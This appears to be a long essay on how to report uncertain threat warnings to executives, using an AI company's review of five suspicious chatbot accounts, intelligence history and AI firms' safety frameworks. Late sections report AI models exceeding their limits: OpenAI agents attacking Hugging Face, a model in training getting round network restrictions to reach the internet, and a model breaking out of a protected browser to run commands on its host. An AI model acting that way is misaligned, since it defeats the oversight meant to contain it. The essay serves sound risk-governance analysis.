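Most doubtful reports are false, and a leader who acts on all of them will soon run out of staff and cooperation. If Keller receives 200 escalated accounts a year and each full investigation takes three working days, she needs almost three full-time investigators. Her colleagues will also learn that her requests usually lead nowhere, and they will answer the next one more slowly.

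Accident reports make it seem that leaders wrongly dismiss warnings more often than they do, because nobody holds an inquiry into a warning that was dismissed correctly. A board of inquiry spent months on the foam that destroyed Columbia, but shuttles came back with an average of 143 marks in their protective tiles, and NASA could not have treated every mark as an emergency and still flown. The strike in January 2003 deserved more attention because the piece of foam was unusually large, the engineers' tests did not cover it, and getting pictures of the shuttle would have taken little effort compared with what was at stake.

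Keller therefore needs a way to tell good reasons for doubt from bad ones. After allowing for the base rate, she can ask whether each further reason would be less likely to arise if the threat were real. If the five users turn out to be on the same course, and its reading list matches their questions, she should lower her estimate, because attackers would rarely fit that description. A reviewer's record of poor judgement is also a fair reason to trust a report less. A product launch on Monday is a bad reason for doubt, because it would be on the calendar whether the users were students or attackers. The reviewer's nervous manner and the fact that nobody has been hurt yet are also bad reasons.

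Even a report that is probably wrong may justify an hour's work when many lives could be at stake, and that is often enough time to find a reading list. If she decides to do nothing more, she should write down her reason in a sentence. The team lead can then challenge the reason if it has nothing to do with the evidence. Anyone who later reviews a sixth account on the same payment card can also check whether the reason still holds.

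## Stating how likely the threat is and how good the evidence is

Ruth Keller needs to know how likely an attack is, and how much she can trust that estimate, before she can prioritize the five linked accounts against the rest of her work. The team lead's first message, "Some concerning activity", included neither. The word "concerning" describes how the writer feels, and a sensible person may be equally concerned about a 1% chance of a massacre and a 60% chance of a stolen password.

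Other common words are little better. "Possible" excludes only what is certain and what cannot happen. A reviewer may call a threat "credible" because the user seems to mean it, because the user could carry it out, or because a trustworthy colleague reported it. A company lawyer may take the word to mean that the case meets the threshold for calling the police, since OpenAI's published rule requires an "imminent and credible risk". Two executives can agree that a threat is credible without noticing that one means a 5% chance and the other 50%.

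### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was on the board that had agreed to this wording. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds it stood for. Kent said he personally put them at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the wording to mean much lower odds.

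Kent then asked his fellow board members, and their figures ran from about 20% to 80%. They had worked on the text together and agreed on the sentence, but they understood it differently. Similarly, the two reviewers of the linked accounts could easily both sign a report that called an attack "a serious possibility" and believe they had settled their disagreement.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the language by attaching a number to each of 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and settled on five phrases; "probable", for instance, meant roughly 75%. They also decided that "possible" should never take an adjective. Analysts would keep it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and use it sparingly so that readers still noticed it.

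Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom he called the poets, defended phrases such as "may well" for their flavour, but Kent thought these phrases only hinted at odds without stating them. Different branches of intelligence also used the same words differently. Analysts of aerial photographs called an explanation "possible" when it was more likely than the others they had considered, which Kent would have called "probable". An AI company's reviewers, security engineers and lawyers may also use the same words to mean different things.

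Kent also noticed that the probabilities multiply when hedges are combined. If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, "we believe it is likely" ought to mean about 56%. Writers usually add "we believe" out of modesty, not to lower the odds, but readers cannot be sure of that. It is safer to use one expression of likelihood for each judgement.

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in a failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. Two months earlier the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had reviewed the plan and given it "a fair chance of ultimate success".

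David Gray, the general who wrote the review, meant this as a warning. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) recounts that Gray later told a historian the Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled reading it much as Gray intended. The head of the Marine Corps, who was one of the officers advising on the plan, thought it "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. Gray gave his figure fifteen years after the defeat, so hindsight may have lowered it, but his readers had clearly come away with different estimates.

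The Chiefs' memorandum also warned that they knew the exiles' fighting ability only from "second and third hand reports", and that ultimate success would need a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Both warnings were in the paragraph before the phrase "fair chance", and the plan's supporters could quote the phrase without them.

The estimate also remained in use after the plan it described had changed. The Chiefs had assessed a landing near the city of Trinidad, where the exiles could retreat into nearby mountains. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) explains that Kennedy then asked for a quieter site, and the CIA chose a bay surrounded by swamps, with the mountains eighty miles away. An estimate should therefore specify the event it refers to. For the linked accounts, "a 2% chance that these users are preparing an attack" is a different claim from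 "a 2% chance of an attack this month".

Officers who inspected the exiles' camp in late February calculated the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and reported that the landing would fail without surprise. If they were right, the landing had at most a 15% chance of success. But the Chiefs' next report to the president was relatively optimistic and predicted initial success. Bates and Rosenbloom describe this as hedging. Whoever shortens a report can cut a number as easily as an adjective, so the team lead should check that hers is still in the version Keller's superiors receive.

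### How widely readers differ

The problem Kent encountered extended beyond his board. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey in which intelligence staff broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed a good deal about other terms.

Climate scientists also have difficulty conveying likelihood in words, and their audience is much larger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, assigns probability ranges to phrases such as "very likely". In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson tested how members of the public in 24 countries read these phrases. On average, people interpreted them as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Putting the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers closer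 to the intended meaning.

If Keller read the team lead's words this way, "very unlikely" would make an attack sound more probable than the team lead meant. Kent feared the opposite mistake. He pointed out that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "unlikely" would probably sound more dismissive than the writer intended. Because readers can err in either direction, a writer cannot correct for the problem by choosing a slightly stronger or weaker word.

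American intelligence agencies now have an official scale, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets out in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). The scale is similar to Kent's chart but not identical.

| Probability | Terms in ICD 203 | Nearest phrase in Kent's chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | almost certainly not (2–12%) |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | – |
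| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | probably not (20–40%) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | chances about even (40–60%) |
| 55–80% | likely; probable | probable (63–87%) |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | – |
| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | almost certain (87–99%) |

Kent treated "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", but the current standard puts the two in separate bands. An executive who learned the terms in one organisation could misread them in another, even if both organisations had defined them carefully.

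A scale also does little good if readers have to look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested how 924 people online interpreted statements that used the ICD 203 terms. Without guidance, interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%. Letting people click for the full table or hover over the phrase to see its range made no substantial difference. Kent's supporters had wanted to print his chart inside the back cover of every estimate, and this result suggests few readers would have benefited. Even with the range in the sentence, about a third of answers missed it, perhaps because readers kept to their own sense of the words.

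Using the official scale for the linked accounts would be harmful. The team lead's estimate is 2%, the share of real threats among accounts that one reviewer had passed on in the earlier worked example. The ICD 203 terms for this are "almost no chance" and "remote". Either would be correct, but Keller would probably stop reading there. "About 2%, or 1 in 50" is also correct, and it lets her judge whether a 1 in 50 chance of many deaths is small.

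### "Low" and "very low" in system cards

AI developers also rate dangers in words. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, and cards from 2026 use ratings such as "low" and "very low". A reader may not know whether "very low" means half as much as "low" or a thousandth. "Low risk" may also mean a small probability, limited harm, or a small increase over what people could already do without the model.

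The probability terms that intelligence analysts use don't help with these ratings. In ICD 203, "very unlikely" can mean a chance as high as 20%, which would be an extraordinarily high risk of catastrophe for a company to accept.

A card defines its rating if it states the event, the period and a probability or range. A list of tests that the model passed may support a rating well, but it doesn't define it. In its pilot sabotage risk report (2025), for example, Anthropic judged the risk that its models' own actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. It gave detailed reasons, but one reader could still take this to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. An executive who has to approve a release should ask what probability the rating stands for, or ask the staff who chose the wording to write down their probabilities separately, as Kent did with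 his board.

### The same likelihood with different evidence

An estimate of 2% can rest on a great deal of evidence or almost none. Analytic confidence is the quality of that evidence, which is separate from how likely the event is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. "We have low confidence that they are planning an attack" could mean that an attack is unlikely or that the reviewers have barely begun to investigate.

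Suppose Keller receives two reports on the same day, each giving a 2% chance of an attack. One concerns the linked accounts, and its figure comes mostly from a rough idea of how often such cases are real. The other concerns five users whose university course the investigators have confirmed. The investigators have also read every conversation and found an innocent reason for all but one question. Keller should treat the reports differently, because another day's work could change the first estimate a great deal but probably wouldn't change the second.

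Suppose a search of published reading lists would find a match for 80% of real study groups and only 5% of attackers. If the search finds a match for the linked accounts, the chance of an attack falls from 2% to about 0.1%. If it finds none, the chance rises to about 9%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 2%, so the present estimate is reasonable, but Keller will soon have a much better one.

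Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), argue that a label such as "low confidence" combines three separate matters: how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree about the estimate, and how much the estimate would probably change with further work. Experts with excellent data can still disagree, for instance, and further work may never improve an estimate that is mostly guesswork.

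In 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Teams ordered to argue the sceptical case gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%. Friedman recounts that Obama complained the debate had brought "not more certainty but more confusion".

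The figures became more useful when Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff had recently had successes, while he had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and distrusted circumstantial evidence. The evidence was no more conclusive than before, but the intelligence agencies had run out of practical ways to learn more, and every week of waiting increased the risk that the man in the compound would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that this last consideration decided the timing of the raid.

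In 2007 President George W. Bush faced the opposite situation over al-Kibar, a site in Syria where analysts believed the government was building a nuclear reactor for military use. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told him that the reactor was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had only low confidence in that judgement because he could find no other parts of one. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, which left time to investigate.

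Even specialists have trouble describing confidence precisely. Friedman and Zeckhauser write that analysts had no reliable evidence about al-Kibar's purpose, and later that the evidence on al-Kibar was more reliable than in the bin Laden case. They may have had different claims in mind, since evidence that a building is a reactor is not evidence of a weapons programme. A writer should therefore say which claim the confidence applies to.

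A confidence label without an explanation is particularly risky. The National Intelligence University notes that the flawed October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it. Morell later judged that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

### Whether officials use confidence statements

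Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether decision-makers respond to these distinctions or only notice that there is some doubt. They gave 223 students at the National War College, mostly mid-career military officers and civilian officials, three hypothetical decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a particular compound at either 60% or 75%. The researchers also varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether they expected more investigation to change their estimate.

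The officials used all of this information. Their support for acting depended on the probability, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of learning more. The effect of reliable evidence on that support narrowly missed statistical significance. The prospect of learning more affected their willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any of their other answers, and willingness to wait is where it should matter most.

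These officials were reading short, tidy descriptions with nothing else to do, while Keller will be reading on a busy evening, so the experiment can't show how much a confidence statement would change a real decision. It does suggest that experienced people can understand one if the writer spells it out. The team lead should tell Keller what the estimate is based on, how far the reviewers disagree and what Friday's checks might change, because "low confidence" alone would leave her to guess which of these was the problem.

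### What numbers do to decisions

Many analysts resist giving percentages because they fear that an executive who sees "65%" will assume somebody calculated it and act more boldly than the evidence justifies. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warned that percentages convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use them to express likelihood.

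Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They asked national security officials and members of the public to judge proposed operations, including a hostage rescue and a drone strike. Some read the probabilities as ICD 203 terms and others read them as percentages, so "likely" in one version was "65 percent" in the other. If percentages create an illusion of rigour, the people who read them should have been keener to act and less interested in gathering more information.

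Some groups were more cautious with numbers and none were bolder overall, so the results don't support the fear that numbers make people bolder. Among 199 officials who judged one version of the rescue, average support for acting was 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with numbers. Their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Online participants were also more cautious about acting when given numbers. In the main sample of 208 officials, support for acting was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, which could easily be chance. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from the smaller survey.

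In the experiment, a cautious official held back from a raid that might kill people, but if Keller is cautious about "2%" and waits for more information, the five accounts stay open. The team lead can reduce the risk of an open-ended delay by saying when the next evidence will arrive. The study is also little help in predicting how people respond to a very small chance of a very large harm, because the probabilities in its rescue scenario were between 50% and 80%.

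In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues found that people producing estimates were more overconfident when they answered in percentages than when they chose from the seven verbal terms. Participants judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The effect was greatest among the poorest judges. One plausible reason is that someone who wants to leave a little room for doubt may write 95%, while the phrase "very likely" extends down to 80%.

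This matters for the linked accounts because 2% is a very confident estimate, meaning that the reviewers expect 49 out of 50 such cases to be harmless. If they tend to overstate their certainty, the true figure may be 5% or 10%. National security officials do seem to have this tendency. A study by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman of more than 60,000 assessments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners found them generally overconfident, according to The Japan Times' *Decision maker, be careful of loudest voices* (2025). Scholars had disagreed about this, and some believed that a risk-averse professional culture made officials underconfident, according to Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025).

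Reviewers can guard against overconfidence by starting from the record of similar cases and adjusting for the details of the new one. They should also write down their estimates separately before discussing them, and keep the figures. After a few years the company could check whether about 1 in 50 of the cases rated 2% likely had been real, although it would need several hundred cases, and the outcomes of many would remain unknown.

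### Whether the precision is false

The objection to numbers is partly right. Reviewers can't tell a 2% case from a 3% case, and putting the chance of an attack at 2.3% would be absurdly precise. But reviewers may still know more than that an attack is "unlikely".

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues measured how much information is lost when probabilities are given in words instead of numbers. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts of political events from a tournament and scored them against what happened. They then rounded the forecasts into broad bands like those of the intelligence standards and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The finer distinctions therefore reflected real knowledge, even about world politics.

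Reviewers at an AI company have a harder task than those forecasters, who answered many questions and soon learned how they had done. Some of the finer distinctions in reviewers' estimates may be worthless. But the distinction between 1% and 5% is worth keeping, and ICD 203 uses a single term for both. Across 200 escalated cases a year, 1% would mean about two real threats and 5% about ten.

The usual reply to the objection is that the writer should give a range and explain where it comes from. A range helps, but it can be ambiguous. "Between 1% and 5%" could mean that one reviewer believes 1% and the other 5%, or that both believe 2% and are allowing for error. A wide range also lets readers choose the end they prefer, much as they did with "fair chance". A range wide enough to be safe from criticism, such as 0% to 50%, is no more informative than "possible".

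A range is more useful when it comes with a single best estimate and a sentence explaining what the range represents. Keller can use the best estimate to weigh the downsides of acting against the harm she might prevent. The range shows her how far the reviewers disagree, which helps her decide whether to ask them why. If she learns that only one of the two knows the subject, she may reasonably adjust the estimate.

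Explaining the basis for an estimate does more to prevent false precision than giving a range. Obama's advisers had given him exact figures, which he thought "disguised uncertainty", and he learned more from hearing how Morell arrived at his 60%. If Keller is told "About 2%, mostly from a rough guess at how often accounts like these turn out to be dangerous", she gets a number and knows that nobody measured it. Explaining the basis does not correct a reviewer's overconfidence, but it lets Keller see what to question.

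Sometimes nobody can give even a rough number. If a model does something in a test that nobody has seen before, the reviewers may have no similar cases to count. Kent's "possible", without a modifier, is then the honest word, as long as the writer also says that nobody can yet estimate the odds and explains what would allow an estimate.

### The evidence paragraph

The estimate needs a short account of the evidence beside it so that Keller can check the reasoning herself. ODNI requires analysts to separate information from their assumptions and judgements, assess plausible alternatives, and identify evidence that would change their minds. It considers alternatives especially important when an improbable event could have grave results. For a warning of misuse, these requirements amount to five things.

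The writer should begin with what the reviewers observed, in terms that somebody else could verify, such as "five accounts share a payment card." The inference comes next, with its probability. "A coordinated group" is an inference here, because one person may have paid for five relatives.

The best harmless explanation comes next, and it should be one that a sceptical colleague would put forward. A weak explanation makes the threat look stronger than it is, and Keller will trust the next report less if she thinks of a better one herself. Leaving out the dangerous explanation is as bad, because the next reader will not know there was one.

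The writer should then identify evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is true, such as the results of the search of reading lists. Further questions on the same subject would be poor evidence, because students and attackers would both ask them. The writer should also say when the evidence could be available, because Keller faces a very different decision if it will take a month than if it will arrive on Friday.

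With these in place, the body of the team lead's message to Keller might read:

> We think there is about a 2% chance, or 1 in 50, that the people using five linked accounts are preparing an attack. If they are, many people could die. The accounts share a payment card, and over eleven days they have sent our chatbot about sixty questions, all on one hazardous subject. Most could come from a university syllabus, but six go further than a course would normally require. One user reworded a question three times after the chatbot refused it. We have read all the questions and found no target, date or stated plan. The most likely explanation is a study group sharing a subscription, and the accounts date from just after the start of term, which fits. The other is that several people have divided up the preparation for an attack. Our evidence for the 2% is weak, because the figure comes mostly from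 a rough guess at how often accounts like these turn out to be dangerous, and we know almost nothing about these users. One reviewer would put it at 1% and the other at 5%. By noon tomorrow we can compare the questions with published reading lists. A match would lower the estimate to nearly zero. If we find no match, we would raise it to about 9%.

The message takes about a minute to read. It contains no more evidence than the reviewers had when the team lead wrote "Some concerning activity", but Keller can now disagree with a specific part of it. She may know that the company's last three cases with a shared payment card were all families. Or she may know that universities seldom publish reading lists for this subject, so finding no match means much less than the team lead supposes.

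## Asking for a specific decision by a set time

Ruth Keller now knows that her reviewers put the chance of an attack at about 2% and that their evidence is weak. But nobody has asked her to do anything, so she could agree with all of it and not act. The team lead still has to tell her what her options are, what downsides each has, when she must decide, and what will happen if she doesn't.

### What silence means

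The unstated default of a message sent "for awareness" is that everything carries on as before. If Keller doesn't reply, the team lead can't tell whether she missed the message, disagreed with it or left it for the morning, and the accounts stay open in each case. Keller may not feel that she has decided anything, because nobody asked her to. The article that President Bush received in August 2001 had the same weakness, because it described a threat but didn't request anything.

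A deadline and a stated default change this. Suppose the team lead writes that, unless Keller decides otherwise by 8 p.m., the duty engineer will tighten the chatbot's filters on the hazardous subject until the reviewers have checked the reading lists. Keller can still refuse, but she has to say so, and she will be refusing a specific measure. US Navy officers call this kind of message UNODIR, short for "unless otherwise directed". A subordinate reports what she is about to do and goes ahead if her superior doesn't reply.

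Experiments on ordinary choices suggest that both features matter. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. For *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010), Shu and Gneezy gave people certificates for a pastry shop. About 31% of those with three weeks to use one did so, compared with 6% of those with two months. An executive handling a possible attack would probably think harder than the people in these experiments, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Keller would reply.

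A default can also be abused. A team lead who writes at 2 a.m. and sets a deadline of 3 a.m. has in effect made the decision herself. The owner needs a fair chance to answer, and the person who carries out the default needs the authority to do so before the case arises. The default should also be something the company can undo the next day, such as tightening filters. Reporting five people to the police doesn't meet that standard, because the police would still know their names even if the company withdrew the report.

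The request should offer more than one option. If the team lead asks only for the model's withdrawal, Keller will probably refuse, and they may never discuss the filters. The options should include doing nothing, along with its risks, so that Keller can see it is a choice.

OpenAI adopted a default of this kind after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives staff 30 minutes to check the most severe alerts from its monitoring system. If they cannot conclusively determine in that time that an alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". On 27 June the default had been to continue the test when in doubt.

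People still have to carry out that pause, and a tired team could let the half-hour pass. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system called Control Room that makes stopping easier. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), a research job must check with Control Room whenever it needs output from a model, and the output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. Engineers call this design "fail-closed", and it covers a case that a deadline can't, when the system for giving the order has stopped working.

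### The action threshold

Whether a measure is worth taking depends on its cost as well as on how likely the threat is. Let p be the probability of an attack, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of a measure, and r the share of the loss that the measure would prevent. If the company does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it takes the measure, it pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. The measure is worth taking when

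C + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, and dividing by rL gives

p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It falls when the possible loss is larger or the measure works better, and rises when the measure costs more.

For the linked accounts, suppose an attack would cause a loss of $500 million. Two weeks of tighter filters for every user would cost $2 million in lost business and staff time, and would prevent half the loss. Withdrawing the model would cost $40 million and prevent 90% of it.

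| Measure | Action threshold | Expected loss prevented at p = 2% | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter filters for two weeks | 2 ÷ (0.5 × 500) = 0.8% | $5 million | $3 million |
| Withdrawing the model | 40 ÷ (0.9 × 500) = 8.9% | $9 million | −$31 million |

An estimate of 2% is high enough to justify the filters but too low to justify withdrawal, so Keller cannot decide what to do by asking whether 2% is "high".

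The formula compares each measure with doing nothing, but when the company has several options, it should also compare them with one another. Withdrawal costs $38 million more than the filters and prevents a further 40% of the loss, so it beats them only if p is above 38 ÷ (0.4 × 500), or 19%. If the search of reading lists has found no match by Friday, the estimate rises to about 9%. At that level, withdrawal would roughly break even, while the filters would have an expected net benefit of about $20 million. An executive who compared withdrawal only with doing nothing might start preparing to withdraw the model, even though the filters would be the better choice.

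### How far to trust the figures

The inputs are guesses, and some matter more than others. One reviewer puts p at 1% and the other at 5%, but both figures are between 0.8% and 8.9%, so their disagreement doesn't affect tonight's decision. The decision is more sensitive to r. If attackers could get round the filters by rewording their questions, and the filters prevented only 20% of the loss, the filters' threshold would rise to 2%, the same as the estimate of p. Keller would learn more from asking an engineer how well the filters work than from getting the reviewers to agree.

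The loss is the hardest input to defend, because most of it consists of deaths. When writing safety rules, American regulators have recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, $500 million is equivalent to about 38 deaths. If the attack could kill 1,000 people, L would be $13 billion, the threshold for withdrawal would fall to 0.3%, and withdrawal would be better than the filters at any probability above 0.7%. The advice to keep the model available therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the attack.

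Some executives will reasonably refuse to put a price on a life. They can instead use the formula to find how large the loss would have to be to change the answer. At 2%, withdrawal becomes better than the filters once the loss exceeds $4.75 billion, or about 365 deaths at the regulators' figure. Keller can judge whether an attack might be that large without defending $13 million as the value of any particular person's life. She should also include in C the costs that fall outside the company. A police referral costs the company almost nothing, so if C counted only the company's own money, the company would refer everyone.

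Small measures also add up. If the company handled 200 cases a year this way, the filters would cost it $400 million. That would still be worthwhile if each case carried a 2% chance of an attack. If the true chance were 0.5%, each use would lose $750,000 on average, and the company would waste $150 million a year on decisions that each looked sensible. With 200 two-week measures a year, about eight would be running at any time. That would amount to a permanent restriction that nobody had approved, and somebody should decide openly whether the company wants one.

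### Waiting, acting and interim measures

Executives often respond to a doubtful warning by asking for more evidence. Waiting is sensible if the evidence will come soon, could change the decision, and little harm is likely in the meantime. It makes no sense if every possible result would lead to the same choice. For example, if the filters cost only $200,000, their threshold would be 0.08%. Even if the search found a match with a published reading list, the chance of an attack would still be slightly above that, so Keller would have no reason to delay the filters until the search was done.

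At $2 million the search does matter, because a match would lower the estimate to about 0.1% and make the filters a waste of money. An interim measure is a limited, reversible step taken while reviewers check a warning. Here it would mean turning the filters on tonight and turning them off tomorrow if the reviewers find a match.

This comparison assumes that the filters' costs and benefits are spread evenly over the two weeks, and counts the wait for the search as one full day. Keeping the filters on for the full two weeks, whatever the search finds, would be worth $3 million on average. Waiting for the result and using the filters only if there is no match would be worth about $4 million. The interim measure would be worth about $4.2 million.

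The interim measure has only a small advantage over waiting in this example because the danger is spread over two weeks, so one night matters little. If half of the preventable harm instead depended on what the users learned tonight, waiting would be worth only about $2 million and the interim measure $4.3 million. Keller does not know which assumption is right, but the interim measure does well under both.

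Interim measures have drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Suspending only the five accounts would be far less disruptive than filtering everyone, but it would alert the users that somebody had noticed them, as OpenAI's ban alerted Jesse Van Rootselaar. They could come back with another payment card or use another company's chatbot. The police may also prefer an account to stay open while they investigate. A tighter filter reveals less to the users, because they expect refusals on a hazardous subject.

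Temporary measures also tend to outlast the doubt that justified them, or to lapse when the person who ordered them is away. Each one needs an end date, a named person to end it, and a condition for ending it early. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined the remaining jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Restarting work in stages spared the company a choice between a complete halt and normal operation.

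In September 2026 a model in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company said in an essay two months later that the pause had done real harm to its competitive position. Interim measures on that scale do commercial harm, so a request for one should estimate the harm from each further day to help the owner decide when to end it.

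### Rules that act on doubt

Some AI companies have written the interim measure into their rules for dangerous capabilities. They apply stronger safeguards when they cannot show that a model is safe enough without them. This reverses the burden of proof in the Challenger decision, where the engineers lost the argument because they could not prove that launching was unsafe.

The action threshold explains why such a rule can be reasonable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for these capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $200 billion in damage, and safeguards costing $100 million would prevent half of it. The safeguards would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 1,000. A model with a dangerous capability will not necessarily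 cause a catastrophe, so suppose it would do so 1 time in 50. The safeguards would then be worthwhile if there were more than a 5% chance that the model had the capability. Few tests can make a company 95% confident that a borderline model lacks it.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protections for a model that reached a capability threshold, and also for one that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

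Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company applied the rule to a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but could not rule out that it needed the protections. The company observed that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. Requiring proof would therefore cause the longest delays when a quick decision was most important.

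The decision put two sets of measures in place. Classifiers scanned users' messages and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. To protect the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run it without safeguards, Anthropic required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions and moderately increase the computing needed. Anthropic could act promptly because it had begun building these protections after its previous model, before it knew it would need them. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary, but it set no date for deciding.

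OpenAI made a similar choice two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code for its users. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI conceded in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. The framework therefore required stronger security and safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI used almost the same words to justify treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

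*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification of ChatGPT agent a significant step. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from the week after the launch, complained that OpenAI had not said whether its security met the High standard, and added that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Both can be right, because OpenAI accepted a duty without waiting for proof, but the public had to trust it to carry that duty out.

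The framework's most demanding test so far came in August 2026 with Astra, OpenAI's then-unreleased model. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and outside organisations to test it.

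This fell short of the strictest wording in the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some Astra work continue under the new controls and did not make clear in its announcement whether those controls were the safeguards the framework requires. The company might answer that it had not yet found the model to be Critical. In that case, its rule for when it "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical was milder than its rule for when a model "has reached" that level. This is defensible, but OpenAI should have written it down beforehand.

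OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer running it. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, work on Astra would have continued under the older controls for more than three weeks. The precaution looks right, but one success cannot show how often such precautions are unnecessary.

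"Cannot rule out" also needs a definition. If the phrase is taken literally, nobody can rule out anything, and a company that wanted to avoid acting could call almost any model "sufficiently far below" the line. A usable rule would specify in advance which test results count as ruling out a capability.

### Companies that rewrite their own rules

A company that writes a rule of this kind can also change it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both conditions for halting development and provisions for updating the policy among the features that such policies share. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees its framework, although a board committee oversees those decisions. AiNews also pointed to a 2025 clause under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable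 safeguards.

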